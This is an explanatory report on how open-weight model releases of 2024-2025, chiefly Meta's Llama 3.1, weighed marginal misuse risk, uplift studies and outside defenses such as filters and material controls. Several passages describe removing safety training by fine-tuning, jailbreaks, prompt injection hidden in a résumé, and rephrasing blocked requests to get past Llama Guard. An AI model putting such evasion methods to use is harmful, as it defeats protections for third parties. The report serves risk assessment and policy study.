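# How open-weight AI releases of 2024–2025 accounted for existing societal defenses

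## What a release assessment compares, and the 2024 test for marginal risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Most companies that publish weights keep the training data and training code private, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source". Well-known open-weight releases of 2024 and 2025 include Llama 3.1 from Meta, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss from OpenAI.

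A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once the public has them, so the case for releasing them often depends on what attackers can already obtain and what other people will do to stop an attack. If attackers can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, a new release gives them little more. The people who could stop an attack include those who host models, patch software or control dangerous materials. Developers cannot establish what attackers already have or what these people will do by testing the model alone.

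### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, easier customization, the ability to run on local hardware, no way to recall a released model, and weak monitoring of its use. The paper attributes most of the benefits, including competition, research and privacy, to the first three. But customization also lets users remove safety training, and the developer cannot see this happen or take the model back.

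A developer cannot fully recall a model after releasing its weights, because people can copy the files. It can ask distribution sites to stop serving the model, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or stop those people from sharing them. In March 2023, for example, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked soon after Meta gave them to researchers who had accepted a non-commercial license.

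Monitoring depends on where the model runs. A user may run it on a personal computer, on rented cloud machines, or through a company that specializes in hosting models, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. By default, the developer sees none of this use. A specialist host knows which model it is serving, so Kapoor and colleagues think developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts, though this would not cover models run on personal computers.

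Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but others can remove those refusals once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews how little effort this takes. A small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Fine-tuning (further training) on ordinary data can also weaken refusals, even when the user has no bad intent. Only one capable team needs to remove the refusals, because it can then publish the altered model for people who couldn't have made it themselves.

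Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. Some find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use for the same purpose. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe. Still, the developer of a closed model can block an account or tighten a filter after discovering abuse, while a publisher of weights has no equivalent option.

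### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model's misuse, regardless of what else the people misusing it could use. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what would happen without it. A model that accurately explains the biology of a dangerous virus may contribute to an attack, which counts toward its absolute risk. If the same explanation is on Wikipedia, providing it adds almost no marginal risk.

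To estimate marginal risk, an assessor has to choose a baseline, meaning the thing to compare the model with. Assessors commonly use three:

- web search and other tools that involve no advanced AI;
- closed models, with allowance for how easily an attacker can get around their safeguards;
- open-weight models that other developers have already released.

Comparisons with the web baseline usually rely on an uplift study, an experiment that compares people doing a task with and without a model's help. For the other two baselines, developers can run the models on the same tests and compare scores. The baseline of earlier open models changes over time, because each new release is added to it.

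The right baseline also varies between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the capability that an immediate release adds for a group, measured at time *t* after the release, as *q* × e^(−λ*t*). Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no adequate substitute by time *t* without the release. The rate λ is how quickly the group would find a substitute, for instance by stealing weights or waiting for a competitor's release.

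Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for scattered defenders. At those rates, after one year, the release adds about 39% of the model's full usefulness for the adversaries and about 50% for the defenders. Opportunists gain nearly all of it because they have almost no other way to get such a model. The argument that someone could get the model anyway is therefore fair for a state agency but poor for an amateur. Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy, because casual misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh what the defenders gain.

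### Where a safeguard can sit

Some safeguards, such as refusals, are part of the model itself. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which Tse and colleagues count among the most durable protections currently available for open weights. Filtered models resist malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, but they can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. A developer can test how well these protections work by attacking its own model before release. One such attack is to train the model further to estimate its worst-case capability, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

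A deployer safeguard is a filter, monitor or access rule run by whoever hosts the model or builds a product on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. When a model is open-weight, a host's filter protects only against people who use that host, and an attacker can choose another host or run the model without one.

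Societal defenses work whichever model an attacker uses. They include software patching, controls on dangerous materials, public health services and the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. Because attackers cannot remove these defenses by retraining a model, they are the natural ones for a developer of open weights to rely on. But the developer does not run them, and the strength of these defenses may vary by country and year.

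### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people attempt 100 attacks of some kind with web tools, 10% of the attempts produce a workable attack, and defenses stop 90% of the workable ones. Ten attacks are workable and one succeeds. A developer then releases a model that raises the workable share from 10% to 15%.

| Share of workable attacks that defenses stop | Successes with web tools | Successes with the model | Successes the model adds |
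|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The model and its effect on attackers are the same in both rows, but it adds five times as many successful attacks where defenses are weak. In general, the number of added successful attacks is the number of attempts, times the increase in the share of attempts that are workable, times the share of workable attacks that get through. A capability test informs only the second factor, so a capability score alone does not give marginal risk.

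The arithmetic holds only if defenses stop the same share of attacks after the release as before, and that share could rise or fall. If defenders use the model to improve their work and stop a little over 93% of workable attacks instead of 90%, the model adds no successful attacks. If the defense is a team of investigators who can handle at most nine cases, six of the fifteen workable attacks succeed, and the model has added five. Kapoor and colleagues give real examples of both kinds of defense. Email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. The police units that investigate child sexual abuse material have limited staff, and a large volume of generated images may overwhelm them.

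Tse and colleagues build the same point into their framework. They treat the deployment environment, the range of attackers and the model's capability as exposure, and societal resilience as the amount of exposure a society can absorb. A release crosses their risk threshold when exposure exceeds resilience, so the same model can cross it in one time or place but not in another. Developers' own frameworks mostly base their thresholds on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High level, at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

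### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, when the US, the EU and the UK were deciding how to treat open weights. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, and several of the companies, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, had a stake in openness. The paper's method borrows from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. One of the paper's two full examples, automated vulnerability detection, shows how the method's six steps work together.

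The analyst first defines the threat precisely, specifying who would attack, with what resources, and by what means. For example, the malicious users who might automate vulnerability detection, the search for security flaws in software, range from lone hackers to states. Writing malware is a different cyber threat and needs a separate analysis, but Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often group the two together.

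The next part of the test is existing risk, the harm that occurs without open models. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders must cover them all. Attackers also already have tools for finding flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until something breaks, have been around for a long time, and Metasploit, a free framework for security testing, can help automate the search.

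The third step is to assess existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the rest. If they can afford to, they run the same detection tools attackers use on their own code and patch what they find. Some pay bounties to outsiders who report bugs, which gives hackers a reason to help.

The open model enters the analysis only at the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that could do this, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open models. The paper also found no large difference in risk between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor for abuse, but has trouble telling an attacker's request to find flaws in code from one by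 the programmer who wrote it. In the paper's appendix, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 each examined code from a recently disclosed flaw, and both identified the buffer overflow, an error that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it.

The fifth step, the ease of defending against new risk, covers what defenders could build or adapt in response. Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had used them in its VirusTotal service to explain what a piece of malware does. Kapoor and colleagues expected automation at this scale to favor defenders, who have better access to their own systems than intruders do.

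Last, the analyst sets out uncertainty and assumptions. In this example, the analyst assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best detection tools, that they will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense will not shift dramatically as models improve.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk of open models for vulnerability detection was low at the time. This conclusion depends largely on the last two steps, because the fourth step produced mainly an absence of reports, which is weak evidence about a technique whose users have good reason to hide it. A much stronger open model could overturn the expectation that defenders will stay ahead, on which the conclusion rests, without changing the first three steps. A judgment from the era of Llama 2 therefore does not automatically apply to later models.

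For the paper's other full example, sexual images made of people without their consent, the same steps led Kapoor and colleagues to the opposite verdict. They judged the marginal risk considerable, and they could point to victims. Altered images like these long predate open models, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But open image models let users fine-tune for a particular victim, and once someone shares the tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. Many of these models run on a MacBook or even an iPhone, so their spread can't be stopped. Platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates that work, but it can't reach encrypted and anonymous channels.

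They acknowledged several limits of the method. It cannot weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or account for what would be lost by not releasing a model, so it cannot by itself determine whether to release one. It covers only known threats. It can also show that a defense requires several parties to act together, as model developers and social media platforms would have to do against intimate images, but it cannot make them cooperate.

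### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse that people commonly associate with open models. They marked each step as complete, partial or absent.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defense | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
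| Targeted phishing | complete | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Cyberattacks with malware | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | complete | partial | absent | absent | partial | complete |
| Biological weapons | complete | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | complete | partial | partial | partial | partial | complete |
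| Non-consensual intimate images | complete | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete |

The studies most often left out evidence of marginal risk and a statement of uncertainty and assumptions, with four of the seven omitting each. Three did not cover existing defenses, and only one of the other four described them completely, although six of the seven fully identified the threat they studied.

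The biological weapons study, by Gopal and colleagues in 2023, had the most gaps. It mentioned some obstacles to a lone attacker, such as the small number of people able to assemble an influenza virus and population immunity from past outbreaks. It did not mention controls on buying raw materials or on benchtop DNA synthesizers, and it did not compare the model's help with information available on the internet.

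The only complete study was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of child sexual abuse material. They first measured the existing problem and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined. They also described the laws and image-matching systems already in use, traced most of the generated images to the open Stable Diffusion models, and discussed the weaknesses of each possible remedy.

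An incomplete score does not mean that a study is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues say that the six incomplete studies do not on their own show that open models increase the risk to society. A missing comparison does not support the claim that marginal risk is low either, and a developer who wants to publish weights on that ground needs to complete the same six steps. The paper also advises developers to say openly which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they recommend or leave to downstream companies. Otherwise each party may assume that another is doing the work.

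### How the US government used the idea

An executive order of October 2023 required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024, the month Llama 3.1 was released. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is based on marginal risk, which it defines more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues did. A risk from a future open-weight model counts as marginal only if it exceeds each of three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from smaller models and non-AI technology such as search engines, and the risk from open weights already in circulation.

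Because all three conditions apply at once, a new model has to be measured against the highest baseline. In the invented example above, the model raised the workable share of attacks from 10% to 15%. If an earlier open model had already raised it to 14%, the new release would add only one percentage point, and with strong defenses it would add 0.1 successes instead of 0.5.

Commenters, including Meta, broadly supported a test for marginal risk. In a comment that appears in the notes to NTIA's *Background* chapter, Meta asked for comparisons with pre-existing technologies and with closed models. That passage does not mention open models already released.

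NTIA intended the test to prevent rules that are stricter for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of benefit and risk. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. A developer can therefore cite low marginal risk as a good reason not to single out its model for restriction, but not as evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

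Based on evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It also noted that getting information may not be the hardest part, since an attacker still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to make the agent. It called the marginal risk of cyberattack unclear and thought phishing was the most likely area of near-term concern. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions.

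NTIA was more concerned about timing. Most research examines models that are already public, so proof of danger might arrive only after the weights had been released. Its answer was to watch closed models as an early indicator and to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. It also held that in many cases the most effective protection lies downstream of the weights, for example in limits on physical materials.

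An appendix shows how that could work for a model that helps someone build a weapon. NTIA offers it as a template and does not recommend the particular thresholds. Officials would consider both how much training a person needs before the model's help is enough and how hard the materials are to buy. If the person needs a specialized master's degree and a specialty supplier sells the materials with no legal restrictions, the template suggests restricting either the models or the materials. If the person needs the same degree but only licensed sellers may supply the materials, and only to licensed buyers, it suggests doing nothing. If the model can guide an average adult, it suggests restricting the models even under those strict controls.

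## Llama 3.1, July 2024: tests against web search

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its research papers call these models Llama 3. Meta ran two uplift studies on them, one on hacking and one on planning a chemical or biological attack. Both compared people who had Llama and the web with people who had only the web, and neither found a statistically significant difference. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking study and automated tests comparing Llama with rival models.

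### The hacking study

Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in offensive security (attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses), and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on each of two challenges of similar difficulty on Hack The Box, a service that hosts practice machines for people to break into. In the first hour, they could search the web but not use a language model. In the second, they could search the web and also ask Llama 405B questions in a chat window.

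The researchers divided an attack into four phases: scanning the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the machine. They counted the phases each person completed and timed each phase. With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

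Some novices reported that the model reduced their mental effort and helped them learn faster. The experts' feedback was more mixed. One found the model good at weighing next steps but poor at naming a specific exploit to try, and another was pleased that it was "as bad as I am" at the challenges. The researchers concluded that any benefit to novices was small and inconsistent.

Every volunteer worked without Llama first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of going second. Someone who had just spent an hour on one machine may have carried a useful technique over to the next, which would make Llama look more helpful than it was. If half the volunteers had used Llama first, practice would have helped both sides about equally. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from Llama. Wan and colleagues mention volunteers whose second hour overlapped with scheduled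 meetings, and others who hesitated to interrupt the model because they wanted observers to have its complete output. In one exchange they print, an answer about printer vulnerabilities took 37 seconds to appear.

Results also varied widely from person to person. The researchers said that, because of this variation and possible confounders, the study could detect only large effects. A 22% gain among novices could therefore be real but not statistically significant.

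### The weapons-planning study

For the weapons study, Meta put participants in teams of two and gave each team six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The plans had to cover acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Meta designed the scenarios with weapons specialists so that teams would have to deal with restricted materials, real laboratory protocols and the risk of discovery.

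The control teams could use the web, and the other teams could use both the web and Llama. Meta gave the model tools to search the web and hundreds of relevant scientific papers, read PDFs, and run code. Someone who only downloads the weights gets none of these tools, so in this respect the test conditions favored the model.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each stage of every plan for scientific accuracy, detail, how well it avoided detection, and how likely it was to work. To reduce bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds. Meta then combined the stage scores into one score per plan. Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. This held for each model (70B and 405B) and for each type of scenario (chemical and biological). Meta judged there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase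 "ecosystem risk" from such weapons, a phrase close in meaning to marginal risk.

In its account of the study, Meta mentions a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants an experiment needs to detect an effect of a chosen size, and describes its sample as sufficient. But it does not report the number of teams, the chosen effect size or any scores, so readers cannot tell whether the study could have detected a 10% improvement in the plans or only a doubling. Meta also does not say whether the version of Llama in the study still refused harmful requests. If it did, some teams may have received less help than an attacker who had removed the refusals would get.

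### Comparisons with rival models

Besides the web, Wan and colleagues used closed models and open-weight models from other developers as baselines in the automated tests, running them on the same tasks as Llama.

One test measured spear-phishing, in which an attacker tailors messages to trick a particular person into doing something harmful, such as opening a malicious attachment. A language model played detailed fictional victims, and the model under test wrote messages meant to win their trust. The researchers ran 250 cases with each model. For Llama, they used a "helpful-only" version without refusals, much like one an attacker could make from the public weights.

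Four people rated ten conversations from each model, without knowing which model had produced them, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The average scores were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, 2.62 for Llama 405B, and 1.53 for the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B. A judge model rated all the cases and ranked Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, close behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of Llama.

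Llama 3 70B judged the attempts, played the victim and was also one of the competitors. It counted 24% of its own attempts as successful and 14% of those by the larger 405B. A bias toward Llama models would have raised their scores, so it would not explain why they came behind GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2.

Wan and colleagues concluded from these results that the Llama models were "unlikely to present a greater risk to third parties" than the open and closed models already available. They were writing about phishing, but in the paper's summary they describe Llama's risks as comparable to those of other leading models across cyberattacks in general. Qwen 2's score is the best support for the narrower claim, because Qwen 2 was more persuasive than Llama and already available to download. GPT-4 Turbo was also more persuasive, but OpenAI can monitor its use. The test's main weakness is the simulated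 victim, who may not react as a real person would.

In another test, Llama worked without a human attacker, issuing its own commands against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities and following the steps of a ransomware attack. In 85 runs, it was good at finding open ports and network services and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but it never exploited one. The researchers rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low. They had not tried fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, or more elaborate agent software, and they acknowledged that a skilled attacker who used these might do better.

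Llama 405B did lead on one set of tasks, in which models had to exploit flaws in toy programs, for example by finding an input that overflows a buffer. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% (23% in the paper's summary) and also outscored Mixtral and Gemini Pro, a closed model from Google. Comparing it with these rivals would suggest that Llama added something new, but Wan and colleagues used a different baseline. They knew of no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools and manual work on real programs. That argument is fair, but it depends on the state of language models in mid-2024 and on tests in which each model had to answer without tools. The researchers themselves cite work at Google that got better results by adding tools.

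### How much the null results rule out

A model fails NTIA's test only if it exceeds every baseline, so one that adds nothing to web search passes without further comparison. Meta therefore did not need to compare weapons plans made with Llama 3.1 to plans made with rival models, but its case depends on whether "no significant difference" from web search means no difference.

Finding no statistically significant difference usually doesn't mean there is no effect. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In a small or noisy study, chance can produce quite large differences, so a real effect can easily go unnoticed. The invented model from earlier raised the share of workable attacks from 10% to 15%. An experiment would need almost 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. With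 31 people in each group, it would miss the rise about nine times in ten.

Meta's studies should do better than that, because a count of phases or a score for a plan contains more information than a pass or fail. But nobody outside Meta can work out how much better without the numbers. To provide evidence of no effect, researchers have to report the range of effects that fit their data, and that range has to exclude every effect large enough to matter. Meta's account of the weapons study gives no such range.

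The tests also varied in how closely they matched what an attacker could do with public weights.

| Test | Compared with | Had Meta removed refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by volunteers | Web search | Not stated |
| Weapons planning | Web search | Not stated |
| Phishing | GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2, Mixtral | Yes |
| Exploiting toy programs | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral | No |

Meta does not report testing a version of Llama fine-tuned for attacks. A helpful-only model shows what Llama can do when it doesn't refuse requests, but further training might add skills it lacks. OpenAI tested that possibility before it released gpt-oss.

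Other studies from the period had also found little gain from AI models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published experiments on biological weapons. The research institute RAND had tested 45 people and OpenAI had tested 100, half of them biologists with PhDs, and neither found a significant gain over using the internet alone. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without fully reporting its methods. Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about these models. They also noted that the experiments covered only information and planning, not the later steps of an attack.

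The agreement among several small studies makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of 2023 and 2024, but each study could have missed the same modest effect.

### Later studies of test questions and attack plans

Stronger models have since produced large gains on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They answered questions on virology and laboratory methods, and some worked on longer design and coding problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

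The novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher still, so the novices were not getting all the help available to them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information that could also serve a weapons program.

Participants in the study knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the public test questions online. These small flaws are unlikely to account for the whole effect, which is big even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

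The participants used mainly closed models, but open-weight models now do well on the same kind of question. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models on a recent version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. All of them scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

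Meta had tested whether people could plan an attack, which takes more than answering questions correctly. The closest later study is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. As in Meta's study, participants had six hours, the control group had only the web, and experts scored the plans. The experts did not know which plans involved AI. One group returned on another day to revise its web-only plans with Amazon's model, which the company had not yet released.

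Amazon defined "material" uplift in advance. At least one aspect of the plans had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who wrote with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met these criteria, and the biological plans were the least concerning. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

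A much larger study with a newer model also found no material uplift in chemical and biological planning, which makes Meta's result more believable. But the Amazon criteria are strict, and a model can help without meeting them. In the chemical scenario, participants who revised their plans with AI improved the operational parts but not the science. Meta did not test radiological weapons.

Smaller trials did find gains. Gupta and colleagues list 2025 trials of biological planning in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 raised performance 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 raised it 1.70-fold. Each condition had only eight to ten people, but Zhang and colleagues note that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The evidence on planning is therefore mixed, although the gains on test questions are clear.

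### Later studies of laboratory work

Laboratory trials are rarer because they are slow, costly and hard to make safe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the web succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the web. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favor of the AI group about a quarter of the time. A trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence that AI helped, but it was also too small to settle much.

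*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half had the web, and the other half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with safety classifiers switched off. The tasks were safe stand-ins for the steps someone would take to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA, and produce a modified virus of a type common in research. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request.

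Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is another null result, but the details Hong and colleagues published show that it rules out little. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the web-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. They had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

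Measures of partial progress were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. Using a statistical model that pooled the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

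The trial used models from the same companies and period as the study of test questions, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy on the test questions had risen fourfold, but the gain in laboratory work was modest and uncertain. The chat logs contain some possible reasons. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task, and a novice had little way to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

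*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across a wider set of evaluations, with large gains in information and low, uncertain gains in carrying out a whole attack. But these laboratory trials tested only novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the size of the gain may depend on what users already know, and experts in neighboring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with good laboratory technique would not face the obstacle that stopped most of the novices.

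These results mostly favor Meta. If stronger models without safety classifiers gave novices only modest help in a laboratory in 2025, Llama 3.1 405B probably gave them little in 2024. Meta's conclusion of low added risk was probably right for novices, though the study behind it could not have shown this.

### A later study of hacking

The hacking result is a less reliable guide to newer models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorized attack on a computer network to find its weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. That person could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and carry out long tasks. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network.

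The researchers awarded points for each security weakness that a participant demonstrated, with more for serious ones. People with AI averaged 65.95 points and people without it averaged 26.75. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. Among those with AI, 65% demonstrated a weakness on the internal part of the network, compared with 15% of those without it. However, the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

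The researchers also let the model attack the network by itself. It scored 76, more than the average person in either group, but never got into an internal machine, while most of the people who worked with it did. Autonomous runs like those in Meta's tests can therefore understate how much the same model helps a person who directs it.

The better model only partly explains the contrast with 2024. Meta's volunteers had one hour and a chat window, while these participants had eight hours and an agent that could act on the network directly. Yu and colleagues also chose their model partly because it rarely interrupted authorized testing with safety refusals. Their study was smaller than Meta's but still found a clear effect because the gains were so large. Gains that large would probably have shown up among Meta's 62 volunteers too, despite the fixed order, so the 2024 result is evidence that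 Llama 405B did not help that much.

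## The outside safeguards Meta relied on

Meta's July 2024 documents contain two assumptions about what others would do after the release. The first is that deployers, the companies that host Llama 3.1 or build products on it, would add filters. The second is about society. In a letter published with the models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that governments and large institutions would hold attackers in check because they have more computing power. Meta built filters and measured how well they work, so there is some data behind the assumption about deployers. The assumption about society rests mainly on a comparison with social networks.

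### Filters for honest deployers

Wan and colleagues expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments" of Llama 3. Meta released three free ones alongside the models.

Llama Guard 3 is a copy of Llama 3 8B that Meta retrained to recognize harmful text. It checks user prompts, model responses, or both against a list of categories such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The host can then log the exchange or block it.

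Prompt Guard is a much smaller model that looks for attempts to manipulate an AI system. These include known jailbreaks tried by users and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as a line in a job applicant's résumé telling an AI hiring assistant what to write. Code Shield scans the code a model produces and blocks insecure patterns before they reach a product.

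Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from outside its training data and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught only 71.4% of the injections hidden in other documents. Code Shield's scanner found 79% of the insecure code in a hand-labeled sample.

Llama Guard 3 reduced violations of Meta's content rules by 65% on average across the company's benchmarks, but it made the system refuse more harmless requests. In English, filtering both prompts and answers cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals. Filtering only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by a quarter, which many hosts might consider a better trade-off. The filter was weaker in some other languages, such as Italian, where filtering both prompts and answers cut violations by 48%.

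For indiscriminate weapons, Meta reports a change of 0% relative to Llama without the filter. If the unfiltered model gave no harmful answers in that category, the filter had nothing to remove, and the change would be 0% however good the filter was. The percentage alone can't show whether Llama Guard would stop a request for help with a weapon.

Llama Guard did less well on requests for help with cyberattacks. Filtering both prompts and answers cut the 405B model's violations by 50.4% but raised false refusals from almost nothing to 10%. These tests used single prompts, whereas a real attacker can rephrase a blocked request. If each new wording had an even chance of getting through, 97% of attackers would succeed within five attempts. A host may do better by checking its logs for repeated attempts and closing the accounts responsible.

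None of this constrains a person who runs a private copy, because there is no host to install the filter or read the logs. In any case, Code Shield and the injection detector in Prompt Guard are meant to protect an application and its users from bad code and from outsiders. Wan and colleagues implicitly recognize that monitoring depends on a host when they recommend it as a remedy for phishing with "benevolently hosted" models.

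The guardrails work only if deployers use them, which matters more for some of Meta's conclusions than for others. Meta judged the risks of phishing, assisted hacking and autonomous attacks from tests without the guardrails, so those conclusions don't depend on what deployers do. For risks to application developers and users, it counted the guardrails as part of the system. This is reasonable for insecure code, because the company that decides whether to install Code Shield is usually the one that suffers if it doesn't. But Meta put requests for help with cyberattacks in the same group, and those attacks harm someone other than the company running the model. A good result with Llama Guard switched on therefore applies only to misuse through hosts that keep it on.

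They also give no figures on how many deployers install guardrails. Filters add delay and block some legitimate requests, so hosts have reasons to leave them off.

### Zuckerberg's argument about large and small actors

Zuckerberg's letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, offers an answer to the problem of private copies. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes the central claim: as long as everyone has "similar generations of models", institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. The argument has three steps:

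1. Open release gives attackers and defenders models of about the same quality.
2. Defenders have more computing power, so they can run more copies of the model for longer.
3. More computing power means more attacks stopped.

This argument differs from the one Meta based on its uplift studies. Under this argument, Llama could help attackers a good deal and society would still be safe, provided it helped defenders more.

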